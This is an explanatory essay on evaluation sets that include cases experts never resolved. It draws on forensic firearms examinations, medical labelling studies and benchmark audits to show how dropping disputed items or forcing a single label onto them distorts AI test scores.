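# Evaluation sets that include cases experts never resolved

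## What makes a case unresolved rather than merely hard or badly labelled?

Researchers use evaluation sets, which are collections of test items, to measure what an AI system can do. Each item normally has one correct answer, and the system's score is the share of items it answers correctly. This works well for arithmetic and most textbook physics, but less well in medicine, forensic science or fact-checking, where qualified people sometimes study a case at length and still cannot determine the answer. Test builders often leave such cases out. Whether they should do so depends first on what makes a case unresolved.

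The bullet that killed Martin Luther King Jr. in 1968 is one example. Police found a rifle near the scene with James Earl Ray's fingerprints on it, and Ray later pleaded guilty to the murder. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked five leading firearms examiners whether that rifle had fired the bullet. According to the National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination*, the panel spent 257 hours on the examination, made 81 comparisons between the bullet and test shots, and could neither identify the rifle nor eliminate it. The FBI had reached the same result years earlier. In 1997 a team working for Ray's lawyers fired 18 more test bullets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tests to Determine if Ray’s Rifle Used on King Are Inconclusive*, twelve of them carried marks that the fatal bullet lacked, but a firearms specialist for the prosecution still saw neither a match nor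 an exclusion. Examiners call such a result inconclusive, meaning that the evidence does not support a definite answer.

Still, the rifle either fired the King bullet or it did not. Whichever happened is the ground truth, even if nobody knows it, and it is what a label should record. The answer key is the set of labels a test builder uses to score a system. A key can be wrong about the ground truth, and nobody can confidently write one for the King bullet.

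### Why each item normally gets one label

A grader needs a single label for each case because counting correct answers requires knowing which answer is correct. Oversight data, the judgements developers use to train or monitor a system, has a similar requirement. If training rewards a model for the better of two replies, somebody has to say which is better.

According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the usual assumption is that each question has one correct or preferred answer. Some test builders delete cases that don't fit this assumption. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, expert reviewers removed any case they could not label without unsupported assumptions, including cases where the moderation policy itself allowed incompatible readings. People who build preference datasets usually collect one opinion per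 example or merge several. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement. Annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those. Major public preference datasets still carry one label per example, so users cannot tell a unanimous judgement from a split one.

### Truth and agreement are separate questions

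Cases can be sorted by whether the test builder knows the ground truth and whether the experts who examine them agree on an answer.

| | Experts agree on an answer | Experts disagree or cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Test builder knows the truth** | Settled | Constructed but disputed |
| **Test builder does not know the truth** | Agreed without independent proof | Unresolved |

A physics problem is settled if any competent physicist can derive the answer. In a constructed case, the builder knows the truth because they made the case. For example, researchers who test firearms examiners fire the bullets themselves, so they know which gun each one came from. Examiners still disagree with one another, and even with their own earlier conclusions. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) found that examiners who saw the same set of bullets twice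 changed their conclusion, on average, in at least one of every seven comparisons. The researchers' answer key is reliable, but it does not show whether the marks held enough information for anyone to reach the answer, so a system that gets it right may have guessed.

Experts can agree on a case without independent proof that they are right. In a dataset of 500 chest X-rays that Elangovan and colleagues analysed, five radiologists independently read each image, and the majority view became the answer key. Even when all five agree, their agreement is good evidence but not independent proof. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree while all misreading a concept, or while all following an unclear instruction in the same way. Test builders generally treat cases with agreement but no independent proof as settled too, which is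 reasonable where the experts have a good record on similar cases that someone could check.

The King bullet belongs in the last cell. The five examiners agreed only that the evidence fell short, which is why the table's criterion is agreement on an answer. A case is unresolved if qualified experts still disagree or cannot reach a conclusion after a stated investigation, and the test builder does not know the truth either.

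An unresolved case can still have wrong answers. Harvey and colleagues note that someone who labels a photo of a tree "strawberry" is wrong even if nobody knows the tree's species. The King panel established the bullet's calibre and manufacturer, so a system that got either wrong would be wrong about a settled fact.

### Four reasons a case stays open

Existing taxonomies mostly sort disagreement by its source. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the annotator, the data or the context, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups it by data, task and annotator factors. Sorting by source helps a team repair its labelling process, but for scoring it matters more whether a case has a right answer and what could reveal it.

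| Why the case stays open | Does a single right answer exist? | Could later evidence settle it? | Best answer from an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is missing or destroyed | Yes | Only if new evidence, or a way to recover the old, turns up | Say that the evidence does not decide the matter, and what is missing |
| Nobody has found the answer yet | Yes | Yes | Say that the question is open as of a given date, or solve it and show the work |
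| The category or question is vague | Not until someone sharpens the question | No, though a better definition could | Answer under each reading, or ask which one the user means |
| Experts apply different standards or values | Not to the judgement in dispute | Only the factual part | Say which standard leads to which conclusion |

The King bullet is a case of missing evidence. It hit bone and broke up, and the rifle marks successive rounds so inconsistently that the panel could not always match its own test bullets to the rifle. A more common example is an unreadable figure on a scanned invoice. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends a label that lists the possible values or marks the field as illegible, instead of "a fabricated single value". Test builders could then measure how often a system correctly declines to give a definite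 answer.

Open questions in mathematics and science need different treatment, because a definite answer may be the best one. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that frontier models have already helped resolve longstanding conjectures. If the answer key lists an open conjecture as "unsettled", a grader will mark down a system that proves it.

Vague questions are a different kind of case, because there may be no hidden fact to find. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". An annotator could label Berlin as a place or as an organisation, and no research on Berlin will show which is right, so whoever writes the instructions has to choose. The paper's example of a post containing a reclaimed slur looks similar but is a case of missing evidence. Whether the post is hate speech can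 depend on who wrote it, which is a fact the annotator lacks.

*Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell which conditions an automatic verifier can check, proposes detecting vagueness by whether models converge on uncertainty, as they should when an item is truly ambiguous. In the study, models instead gave confident but opposite answers, and one model reversed itself when the wording changed but the meaning did not. The paper attributes this to the models being unreliable. The reversals support that interpretation well, but the confident contradictions are weaker evidence, because people with different standards also contradict each other confidently. The paper acknowledges that some of its items have no fact of the matter, and that a single model's confident label on those items is meaningless.

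Differences in standards or values can persist even when everyone has the same evidence and understands it. *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement* describes a researcher and a policymaker who permissibly give different weight to the same bodies of evidence, so neither has made an error. If the policymaker had instead ordered a cull of wild horses after misunderstanding the research, there would be a mistake to correct.

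Experts can also apply different standards to a question of fact. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) suggests that some examiners, by inclination or because of laboratory policy, hesitate to rule out a gun unless they have it. Two examiners may then see the same marks and report different conclusions. There is a single right answer about which gun fired the bullet, but there may not be one about whether the marks are enough to say so. A test builder has to know which question the label answers.

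Experts can disagree about a case for more than one reason at once. *Why do scientists disagree?* makes this point about scientific disputes in general, which can stem from both the experts themselves and uncertainty in the world.

### Label errors, carelessness and difficulty

Disagreement alone does not show that a case is unresolved, because often the answer key or the grader is wrong. Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit questions from six physics benchmarks and decide whether each apparent failure came from the model, the grader or the benchmark. In the three sets drawn from public sources, the audit covered questions that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and the physicists attributed only four of 152 cases to the model. In one of the others, the grader had given zero credit for a rope tension because the model wrote the correct expression in a different algebraic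 form. On another benchmark, of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the experts repaired 29 questions and discarded only one. Almost all of these cases were settled, and the fault was in the benchmark or the grading.

In a smaller audit, *DeepFact* (2026) compared an AI fact-checker's verdicts with the labels in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and found 29 disagreements. In 12 of them, the abstract supplied with the claim did not support the label. Experts then judged the other 17 without knowing the source of either verdict. They resolved ten, siding with the fact-checker on four, but were not confident enough to decide the other seven. About a quarter of the 29 cases were therefore unresolved in the sense used here, at least for those experts. A disagreement with a label does not by itself show whether the label is wrong or the case is unresolved.

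Careless annotation can also make a case look unresolved when it isn't. Harvey and colleagues distinguish error, where an annotator did not follow the instructions, from ambiguous instructions and from impossible tasks, where the data do not contain the answer. They cite research showing that managers often treat all low agreement as error and refuse to pay the annotators, which cannot help if the task was impossible. Asking the same person to label an item twice can help detect carelessness, since random slips should not repeat. But trained firearms examiners also change their minds on a second look, so inconsistency does not prove carelessness.

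Hard cases are easier to mistake for unresolved ones than badly labelled cases are. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists four features of hard benchmark items, and one of them is that the ground truth "is itself contested or requires expert judgment to establish". This combines two conditions that should be kept separate. An item that requires expert judgement is hard, but it has an answer key once experts have established the answer, whereas an item they still contest has no key. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, gave crowdworkers a list of possible reasons for disagreement that included easily missed details and a need for more expertise. Both reasons describe hard cases, because a more careful or more knowledgeable reader could settle them.

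### Disagreement among competent experts

In 1996 the decision researchers Mumpower and Stewart argued that we should expect competent and unbiased experts to differ on complex, changing problems. Slides from the FDA, the American drug regulator, contrast this with an older view that real experts agree, so disagreement shows incompetence or bias. In Mumpower and Stewart's typology, as summarised by Schaekermann and colleagues, personality-based disagreement comes from incompetence, venality or ideology. Judgement-based disagreement comes from missing information, and structural disagreement comes from experts defining the problem differently or organising it around different principles.

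Disagreement that comes from experts' personalities gives a test builder a reason to change the panel. The other types of disagreement remain even with a good panel, and they roughly match the division between facts that experts can't establish and questions with no single answer. The match is imperfect because experts can organise a problem differently and still disagree about a fact, as scientists with rival theories do.

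According to Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, a disagreement is rationally irresolvable when no method is available that both parties believe is a proper way of finding out whether the claim is true. The standard example is a creationist and a scientist who disagree about the age of the Earth because they trust different sources. If the creationist accepted even one geological method as able to override scripture, the dispute would become resolvable. Availability comes in degrees. The parties may be unable to reach an authority they both trust because they have run out of petrol, a decisive experiment may not be possible yet, or no method may ever exist.

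Melchior also separates resolving a disagreement from settling a question. Two people who both suspend judgement no longer disagree, but they have not found the answer. The King examiners are in this position, so their case is unresolved without being a rationally irresolvable disagreement. By contrast, a creationist and a scientist may never agree on the age of the Earth, yet a test builder would call the matter settled because the panel would consist of geologists.

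### A panel, a procedure and a date

The result depends partly on who is chosen for the panel, even among people with the same training. Elangovan and colleagues argue that when two doctors disagree and a third breaks the tie, the third doctor's label is just another expert's opinion, since a different tie-breaker might have chosen the other label.

Whether a case is resolved depends just as much on procedure. Firearms examiners in the bullet study complained that they could not do what they would normally do, such as fire more test shots from the gun. Some of their inconclusive answers might have become definite in an ordinary laboratory. In the Ray case, the comparison of bullet and rifle remained unresolved, but the House committee also considered fingerprints, witnesses and Ray's own admissions about the rifle, and concluded that he fired the shot.

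The date of an "unresolved" label matters because methods change. The University of Rhode Island's *R.I. State Crime Laboratory at URI site of tests 25 years ago* (2022) explains that the 1997 retest went ahead after its lead examiner testified that a scanning electron microscope, which firearms examiners did not use in 1968, might reveal something new. But in Cannon's *Fbi Bites The Bullet*, a member of the earlier examination says that, given the state of the bullet, experts could keep looking until 2050 without getting a different result. The microscope did not settle the matter. A test builder who had marked the case unresolved in 1996 would have had good reason to reopen it in 1997, and would then have marked it unresolved again with the new date.

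## How much expert disagreement remains after further investigation?

Calling a case unresolved implies that someone investigated it, but most figures on disagreement measure first impressions. Annotators label each item once, alone, and nobody revisits the items they disagreed on. A few studies have let people who disagreed reconsider the items, usually with access to each other's reasons. This settled many of the disagreements, but far from all of them.

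### A second look at the same cases

In 2018, Schaekermann and colleagues paid 316 online crowdworkers to classify short texts. In the first task, workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. The researchers chose reviews on which earlier annotators had split three to two. In the second task, known as relation extraction, workers decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. This task came with a written definition, and 25 of its 40 sentences had an answer key.

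Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then put the workers into groups of three with exactly one dissenter, and the groups discussed each disputed text in two rounds of online chat. Afterwards each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. Because some workers dropped out, a third of the 308 groups in the analysis had only two members, one on each side.

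The study doesn't give an overall share of cases left unresolved. Among the groups that began two against one, about half ended with the majority's label, and the rest either stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's label. Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. Personal taste mattered most. The odds of agreement were almost 90% lower if everyone in a group gave that reason than if nobody did. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. The type of task made no significant difference, even though workers on the sarcasm task had no definition to refer to.

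*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) measured how much disagreement remained among 36 sleep technologists after adjudication. The technologists read overnight recordings of brain waves, eye movements and other signals, and assigned each 30-second window to one of five stages: wake, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. Three technologists first labelled each of 12 patients' recordings independently. They disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows, or 44%.

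Each technologist then reviewed the disputed windows in turn, seeing the others' labels and any reasons they had already given. To save a label, the reviewer had to cite at least one rule from the field's scoring guidelines. After three rounds, one per technologist, 1,667 windows were still unresolved, or 37% of the disputed windows and 16% of all windows. One participant said, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective."

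The best predictor of a lasting dispute was that only some panel members cited slow brain waves, a mark of deep sleep. This is partly circular, since experts who choose different stages will usually cite different features, but it suggests that they disagreed about what the recording showed and not only about what the rules meant. The 30-second windows in which the signal changed more were also more likely to remain unresolved. Such a window may contain parts of two stages, while the guidelines allow only one label.

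Panels that mixed experienced and less experienced technologists left more disputes unresolved, as did panels reading the recordings of patients with Parkinson's disease. Both findings are weaker than the thousands of windows analyzed might suggest, because there were only 12 panels, each with its own patient, and only three of the patients had Parkinson's.

The 37% also depends on a fairly quick procedure. The first reviewer saw the other labels but no reasons, and couldn't respond to the reasons given later. The researchers estimated that the initial labelling and one review took three hours. With roughly 860 windows per recording, 380 of them disputed, that is about nine seconds per judgement. A longer investigation would probably have settled some of the 1,667 windows.

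### Disputes that survive more people or longer arguments

Adding raters does not necessarily resolve a disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "Ana stopped at the bakery" implies that she bought something. Disagreements often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context raters saw. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, cite this work as showing that such splits often come from ambiguous or underspecified language, not careless annotation. When the language is ambiguous, extra raters can measure the split more precisely but can't remove it.

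Disagreement can also persist after longer arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were worried experts in relevant fields, and eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The worried group put the probability at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project.

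The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited people who already disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary expert disputes survive discussion. It does show that informed people can spend weeks on each other's arguments and still disagree strongly when the evidence that would settle the question does not exist yet.

Scientists who run joint studies with their theoretical opponents (adversarial collaborations) report more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory holds. So two scientists can learn a lot from each other and still disagree about the original question.

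### Experts judging AI output

Developers also ask experts to judge what AI systems write, and studies of these judgements mostly measure disagreement without trying to resolve it. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing AI systems, physicians read a system's reply and decided whether it met a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians did not discuss their disagreements, and 94.1% of cases had only two graders, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements would remain after further review.

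The analysis explains few of the splits between physicians. Differences in how strictly physicians grade accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Medical specialty and the wording of the case were of almost no use for predicting a split.

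Graders did disagree more often when information was missing. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where medicine itself had no clear answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as when there was no uncertainty.

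That last figure is surprising, but a plausible reason is that the physicians were grading a reply, not answering the medical question. Two doctors who know that the evidence on a treatment is inconclusive can agree that a reply explained this well.

Agreement was much worse in mental health. Jafari and colleagues gave three psychiatrists 90 minutes of joint training, then asked them to score 360 AI replies to invented messages from people in distress on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, though the gap between suicide and the least divisive topic, ADHD, was only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

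Experts agreed least on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply acknowledges the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a score of 2 out of 5. A more lenient colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the strict psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high scores only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

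In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by an AI system, with four researchers rating each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. To see whether the discussion helped, Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of a separate pair who had discussed the same proposals.

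Agreement was 53% before discussion, barely better than a coin toss, and 49% after. It rose only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. After discussion there were only 65 of these, fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance. Filtering by confidence seems to have raised agreement at least as much as discussion did.

### Would better guidelines or more time close the gap?

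These experts might all agree if they had clearer instructions or longer to think. The best evidence for this is the reasons people gave for disagreeing. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. The shares below are theirs, but the last column is an inference about what might help.

| Cause of disagreement in TASTE | Share | What might remove it |
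|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | More time or care |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Better guidelines |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | More time, or a better-informed panel |
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% | Running the experiment |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Nothing, unless someone picks the weights |
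| Other | 19% | Unknown |

The first four causes add up to 37%, and ordinary improvements could plausibly fix them. The next 23% concerns facts that nobody has yet, so more reading would help only a little. Another 21% concerns what makes research valuable, which no experiment would settle.

The HealthBench figures allow a similar rough estimate. In the tagged part of the dataset, physicians disagreed on about 19% of cases overall. If supplying the missing context and fixing the ambiguous phrasing lowered disagreement on the affected cases to 13.2%, the rate found where there was no uncertainty, overall disagreement would fall to about 13%. Better test design would then remove around a third of the disagreement. Some of the remainder may be inconsistency within individual physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite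 a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline slide again gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Guidelines alone can settle some disagreements but not others. The sleep technologists already had detailed guidelines, which the researchers turned into 36 rules. A rule can specify which sleep stage to assign when slow waves are present, but it can't make two people agree on whether the waves are there. On the boundaries factor in mental health, one more sentence in the instructions, stating whether a reply must remind users that they are talking to an AI, could have removed most of the dispute. Adding it would have meant choosing between the psychiatrists' standards, without showing that either was mistaken.

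The objection about time is harder to dismiss, because most of these studies gave people little of it. A reader of the post announcing *TASTE* on LessWrong, an online forum, calculated that researchers had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The technologists had far less time per window. Participants in the exchange on AI risk had much longer and still disagreed, but they were chosen for their strong disagreement and were discussing an unusually distant event.

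Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion would not have helped their psychiatrists. They give three reasons:

- The psychiatrists had already trained together, and further training might produce conformity instead of independent judgement.
- They disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, not because they misunderstood the instructions.
- Discussion can find the correct answer only if there is one. As one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response."

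The study did not have the psychiatrists discuss their scores afterwards to test any of this. Ninety minutes is a short time to agree on eight rating scales, so the first reason is not strong evidence that training had reached its limit. The second reason is more convincing, at least for boundaries, where the interviews closely match the scores.

The third reason holds for some factors but not others. How explicitly an AI system should describe its limits is a question of standards, while how likely a reply is to cause harm is partly a question of fact, even if nobody can follow up enough users to find out. The psychiatrists disagreed badly on both. Discussion might improve their estimates of harm, for example if one of them knew of relevant research, but still leave them divided on what standards an AI system should meet.

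Further investigation can resolve a substantial part of expert disagreement. Even in a hurried procedure, technologists settled 63% of their disputed windows. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that enough time and good enough instructions would settle every dispute.

### Whether a consensus is evidence of truth

Discussion may settle some cases wrongly. Before their main study, Schaekermann and colleagues watched three sleep technologists argue over recordings in person and noticed a bias towards whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert, so they hid participants' names and backgrounds in the online version. Requiring agreement also adds pressure. In research that their 2018 paper cites, jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their assessments more often and were more confident in the result. Firearms laboratories have a related problem when a second examiner checks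 a comparison already knowing the first examiner's conclusion.

Researchers need cases with a known answer to tell whether good reasons or social pressure changed people's minds. The crowdworkers' sentences about people and places provide a small test. Workers who discussed their disagreements ended up more accurate than both workers who reconsidered alone and workers who learned that others disagreed but could not talk to them. Since learning of the disagreement did not help by itself, the improvement probably came from the reasons people exchanged. However, the two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, and the scores left out answers of "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the harder cases.

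In the same data, groups were more likely to agree on the wrong label when more of their members thought that the case needed greater expertise. A panel that lacks the necessary knowledge can still reach a consensus, and someone who sees only the final label would not know that the panel had doubts.

Schaekermann and colleagues also looked for groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. They found that groups split two to one adopted the majority's label about half the time, and concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink. This is weak evidence because the other outcomes include groups that stayed divided, so the result does not show that dissenters were as persuasive as majorities. Following the majority is also not a mistake when the majority has the better argument.

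In the sleep staging study, the technologists trusted the final version more than their own first attempt, and the revisions were large enough to matter medically. In one recording, the share of sleep classed as REM, which doctors use in diagnosis, fell by 7.5%. There was no answer key, so nobody can tell from the study whether the revised figures were more accurate.

Without an answer key, a test builder can still check whether people who took no part in the discussion agree with its consensus, as Baig and colleagues did, though even their agreement is not independent proof. If two researchers only talked each other into an opinion, a separate pair would have no reason to share it. In TASTE, discussion did not bring researchers' opinions closer to those of outsiders overall, and a test builder who looked only at agreement within each pair could have missed this.

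## What happens to test scores when unresolved cases are dropped or given a forced label?

When a panel still disagrees about a case after discussion, test builders usually either delete it from the test or give it a single label. They typically use the majority's answer or a senior reviewer's as the label, then score the case like any other.

Some studies drop some unresolved cases and give others a forced label. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, asked six dermatologists to diagnose 270 skin images. The researchers compared systems with the majority diagnosis, and because six people can tie, the most experienced dermatologist gave an extra assessment. They excluded images without a majority from the comparison, along with any answer in which a dermatologist expressed uncertainty.

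### The case for deletion

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) give the best argument for dropping unresolved cases in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* Developers tend to retire a benchmark once the leading models score 90% to 95%, on the assumption that the remaining errors come from faults in the answer key. But some of those errors may be real failures, and someone who wants to use a model in a hospital or an insurance company needs to know which. Vendrow and colleagues therefore propose "platinum benchmarks", which contain only clear questions with correct labels, so that a model can score 100% and any error is the model's own.

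To build them, they took samples from fifteen older benchmarks covering school mathematics, logic, reading and similar skills. They gave each question to several models and examined by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and deleted questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as an arithmetic problem that mentioned ten cattle stalls at first and twenty later. They relabelled one set of questions, about photographs, from scratch. Of the other 3,062 questions, they deleted 310 and corrected the labels of only 26.

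On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, models made an average of 18.8 errors on the original 300 questions and 4.3 on the cleaned version. In eight of the 14 benchmarks where Vendrow and colleagues could make this comparison, faults in the benchmark caused more than half of the models' apparent errors.

The errors that remained were informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, correctly worked out that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". When the researchers generated similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. In a noisy benchmark, a reader could easily have dismissed such an error as a bad label.

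The models in the study are now old, but the argument has become stronger because as models make fewer real mistakes, the same number of bad items accounts for a larger share of their failures. In the physics audit described earlier, experts attributed only four of 152 failures to the model.

Deletion can remove useful items along with bad ones. One of the deleted photograph questions asked whether a baby was wearing socks, which was impossible to tell from the picture. A good system would report that the evidence was missing. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, includes questions that the passage does not answer, to check whether a system will decline to answer them. Many of these were nonsense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", and deserved to be removed, but the cleaned test also has fewer questions that a system should decline to answer.

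The search method also slightly favours the models. Vendrow and colleagues checked only questions that at least one model got wrong, so if every model's answer to an ambiguous question happened to match the answer key, the question stayed in and counted as a success.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which experts have settled 800. On each of the other 200, they are evenly split between two answers, so the test builder tosses a coin to choose the label. System A gets 95% of the settled items right and system B gets 90%. On the split items, any system that picks one of the two answers will match the label half the time on average.

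| System | Score with the 200 items deleted | Expected score with forced labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 86% |
| B | 90% | 82% |
| Perfect on settled items, picks an answer on the rest | 100% | 90% |
| Perfect on settled items, says that the rest are unsettled | 100% | 80% |

With forced labels, A gets 760 settled items and about 100 unresolved ones right, for a score of about 86%. B gets 720 and about 100, for about 82%. The gap between them shrinks from five points to four, and even a perfect system would average only 90%. Someone who did not know about the coin tosses would conclude that the perfect system makes mistakes on a tenth of the test.

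Neither score measures whether a system was falsely certain about the 200 split items. Deletion removes those items, so a system that would have answered each one confidently gets the same score as one that would have explained the disagreement. Forced labels are worse in this respect because the answer key gives no credit for identifying a case as unsettled. The system in the last row is right about everything, including which cases are unsettled, yet it scores below both A and B.

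The coin tosses also add random variation to the scores. This hardly matters with 1,000 items, but many expert tests are much smaller. In a 100-item test with the same proportions, A would lead B by 76 to 72 on the settled items. If the two systems gave different answers on ten of the 20 split items, the coin tosses would put B ahead about 5% of the time and produce a tie another 12% of the time.

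### Why disputed labels make experts look like guessers

Real labels are rarely random, since most panels have a majority. Elangovan and colleagues work out what scores to expect in that case. If three of five experts choose an answer, the best estimate is that another expert of the same kind has a 60% chance of choosing it too. That expert would therefore score about 60% on items with a three-to-two split, while someone guessing at random between two answers would score 50%. On unanimous items, the expert would score close to 100% and the guesser still 50%. The more disputed items a test contains, the less well it distinguishes the expert from the guesser.

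They tested this on CheXpert, the set of 500 chest X-rays mentioned earlier. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the five radiologists on the panel split three to two on 142 images, split four to one on 196, and agreed on 162. Based on these splits alone, another radiologist should match the majority label about 80% of the time. Three other radiologists matched it 81% of the time on average.

The researchers then compared those three radiologists with AI models at each level of agreement. These are the accuracy figures for Google's Gemini 3.0, with the radiologists' average first:

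| Finding | Panel split 3–2 | Panel split 4–1 | Panel unanimous | All 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, such as tubes | 67% vs 62% | 90% vs 77% | 98% vs 72% | 93% vs 72% |
| Enlarged heart | 66% vs 63% | 79% vs 72% | 98% vs 91% | 81% vs 75% |
| Lung opacity | 62% vs 59% | 83% vs 82% | 96% vs 89% | 86% vs 81% |

The clearest result is for medical devices. The model trailed by 26 points on the 345 images where the panel was unanimous and by five points where the panel was most divided, though that group had only 50 images.

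Elangovan and colleagues put more emphasis on cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many positive cases a system finds with how many of its positive answers are correct. The model almost matched the radiologists across all 500 images but trailed them by 0.35 on the 162 images where the panel was unanimous. That gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about six of the 162 images showed an enlarged heart. The gap in accuracy on those 162 images was seven points, the same as on the images that split the panel four to one.

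Disputed labels can also hide differences between models. The older Gemini 2.5 looked slightly better than Gemini 3.0 on the three-to-two images, but Gemini 3.0 did better on the unanimous ones. Four language models also differed less on disputed items in MNLI, a much larger dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They scored between 50% and 61% on items that had split the annotators three to two, and between 69% and 89% on unanimous ones.

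The paper reports a similar result for about 200,000 mammograms, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers had no independent doctor's reading. They simulated one by drawing from the labels that made up the answer key, so the simulated doctor was guaranteed to score 100% on unanimous cases.

When even experts score low, Elangovan and colleagues suggest reporting scores separately for each level of agreement rather than deleting the disputed items. This costs more because each item needs several labels, but it shows whether a system that seems to match experts still does so on items where the experts agree.

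### How far a score depends on the chosen label

A forced label can also make a system look better than it should. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied AI classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions. For each case, several dermatologists listed the conditions they considered possible, most likely first. The usual way to turn these lists into an answer key is to give a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. The condition with the most points becomes the correct answer, and the other listed conditions don't affect the classifier's score.

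Stutz and colleagues instead used the lists to simulate 1,000 answer keys that the dermatologists' opinions could reasonably support, and scored the classifiers against each one. For at least a quarter of the cases, it was significantly uncertain which condition should come first. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on the simulated key, and it was typically higher on the usual single key than on average across the simulated keys.

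In one of the paper's examples, six dermatologists disagreed about a photograph. The two leading candidates were haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Both classifiers being compared listed haemangioma among their top three conditions, but only one also listed melanoma. If the answer key lists haemangioma, both get full credit. Under one of the paper's two statistical methods, the classifier that left out melanoma was right for 70% of the simulated keys, while the other was right for all of them.

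These results don't contradict the worked example, where forced labels lowered the scores, because the two make different comparisons. The worked example compares a test that includes disputed items with one that leaves them out, while Stutz and colleagues keep the same items and compare one fixed key with many plausible ones. They had also trained the classifiers on labels combined in the same way as the usual key, which probably helped the classifiers match that key.

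The size of the overstatement depends on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so the paper reports results for a range of levels rather than one corrected score. Adding dermatologists could even hide the problem, because with enough of them split 51 to 49, every simulated answer key would put the same condition first.

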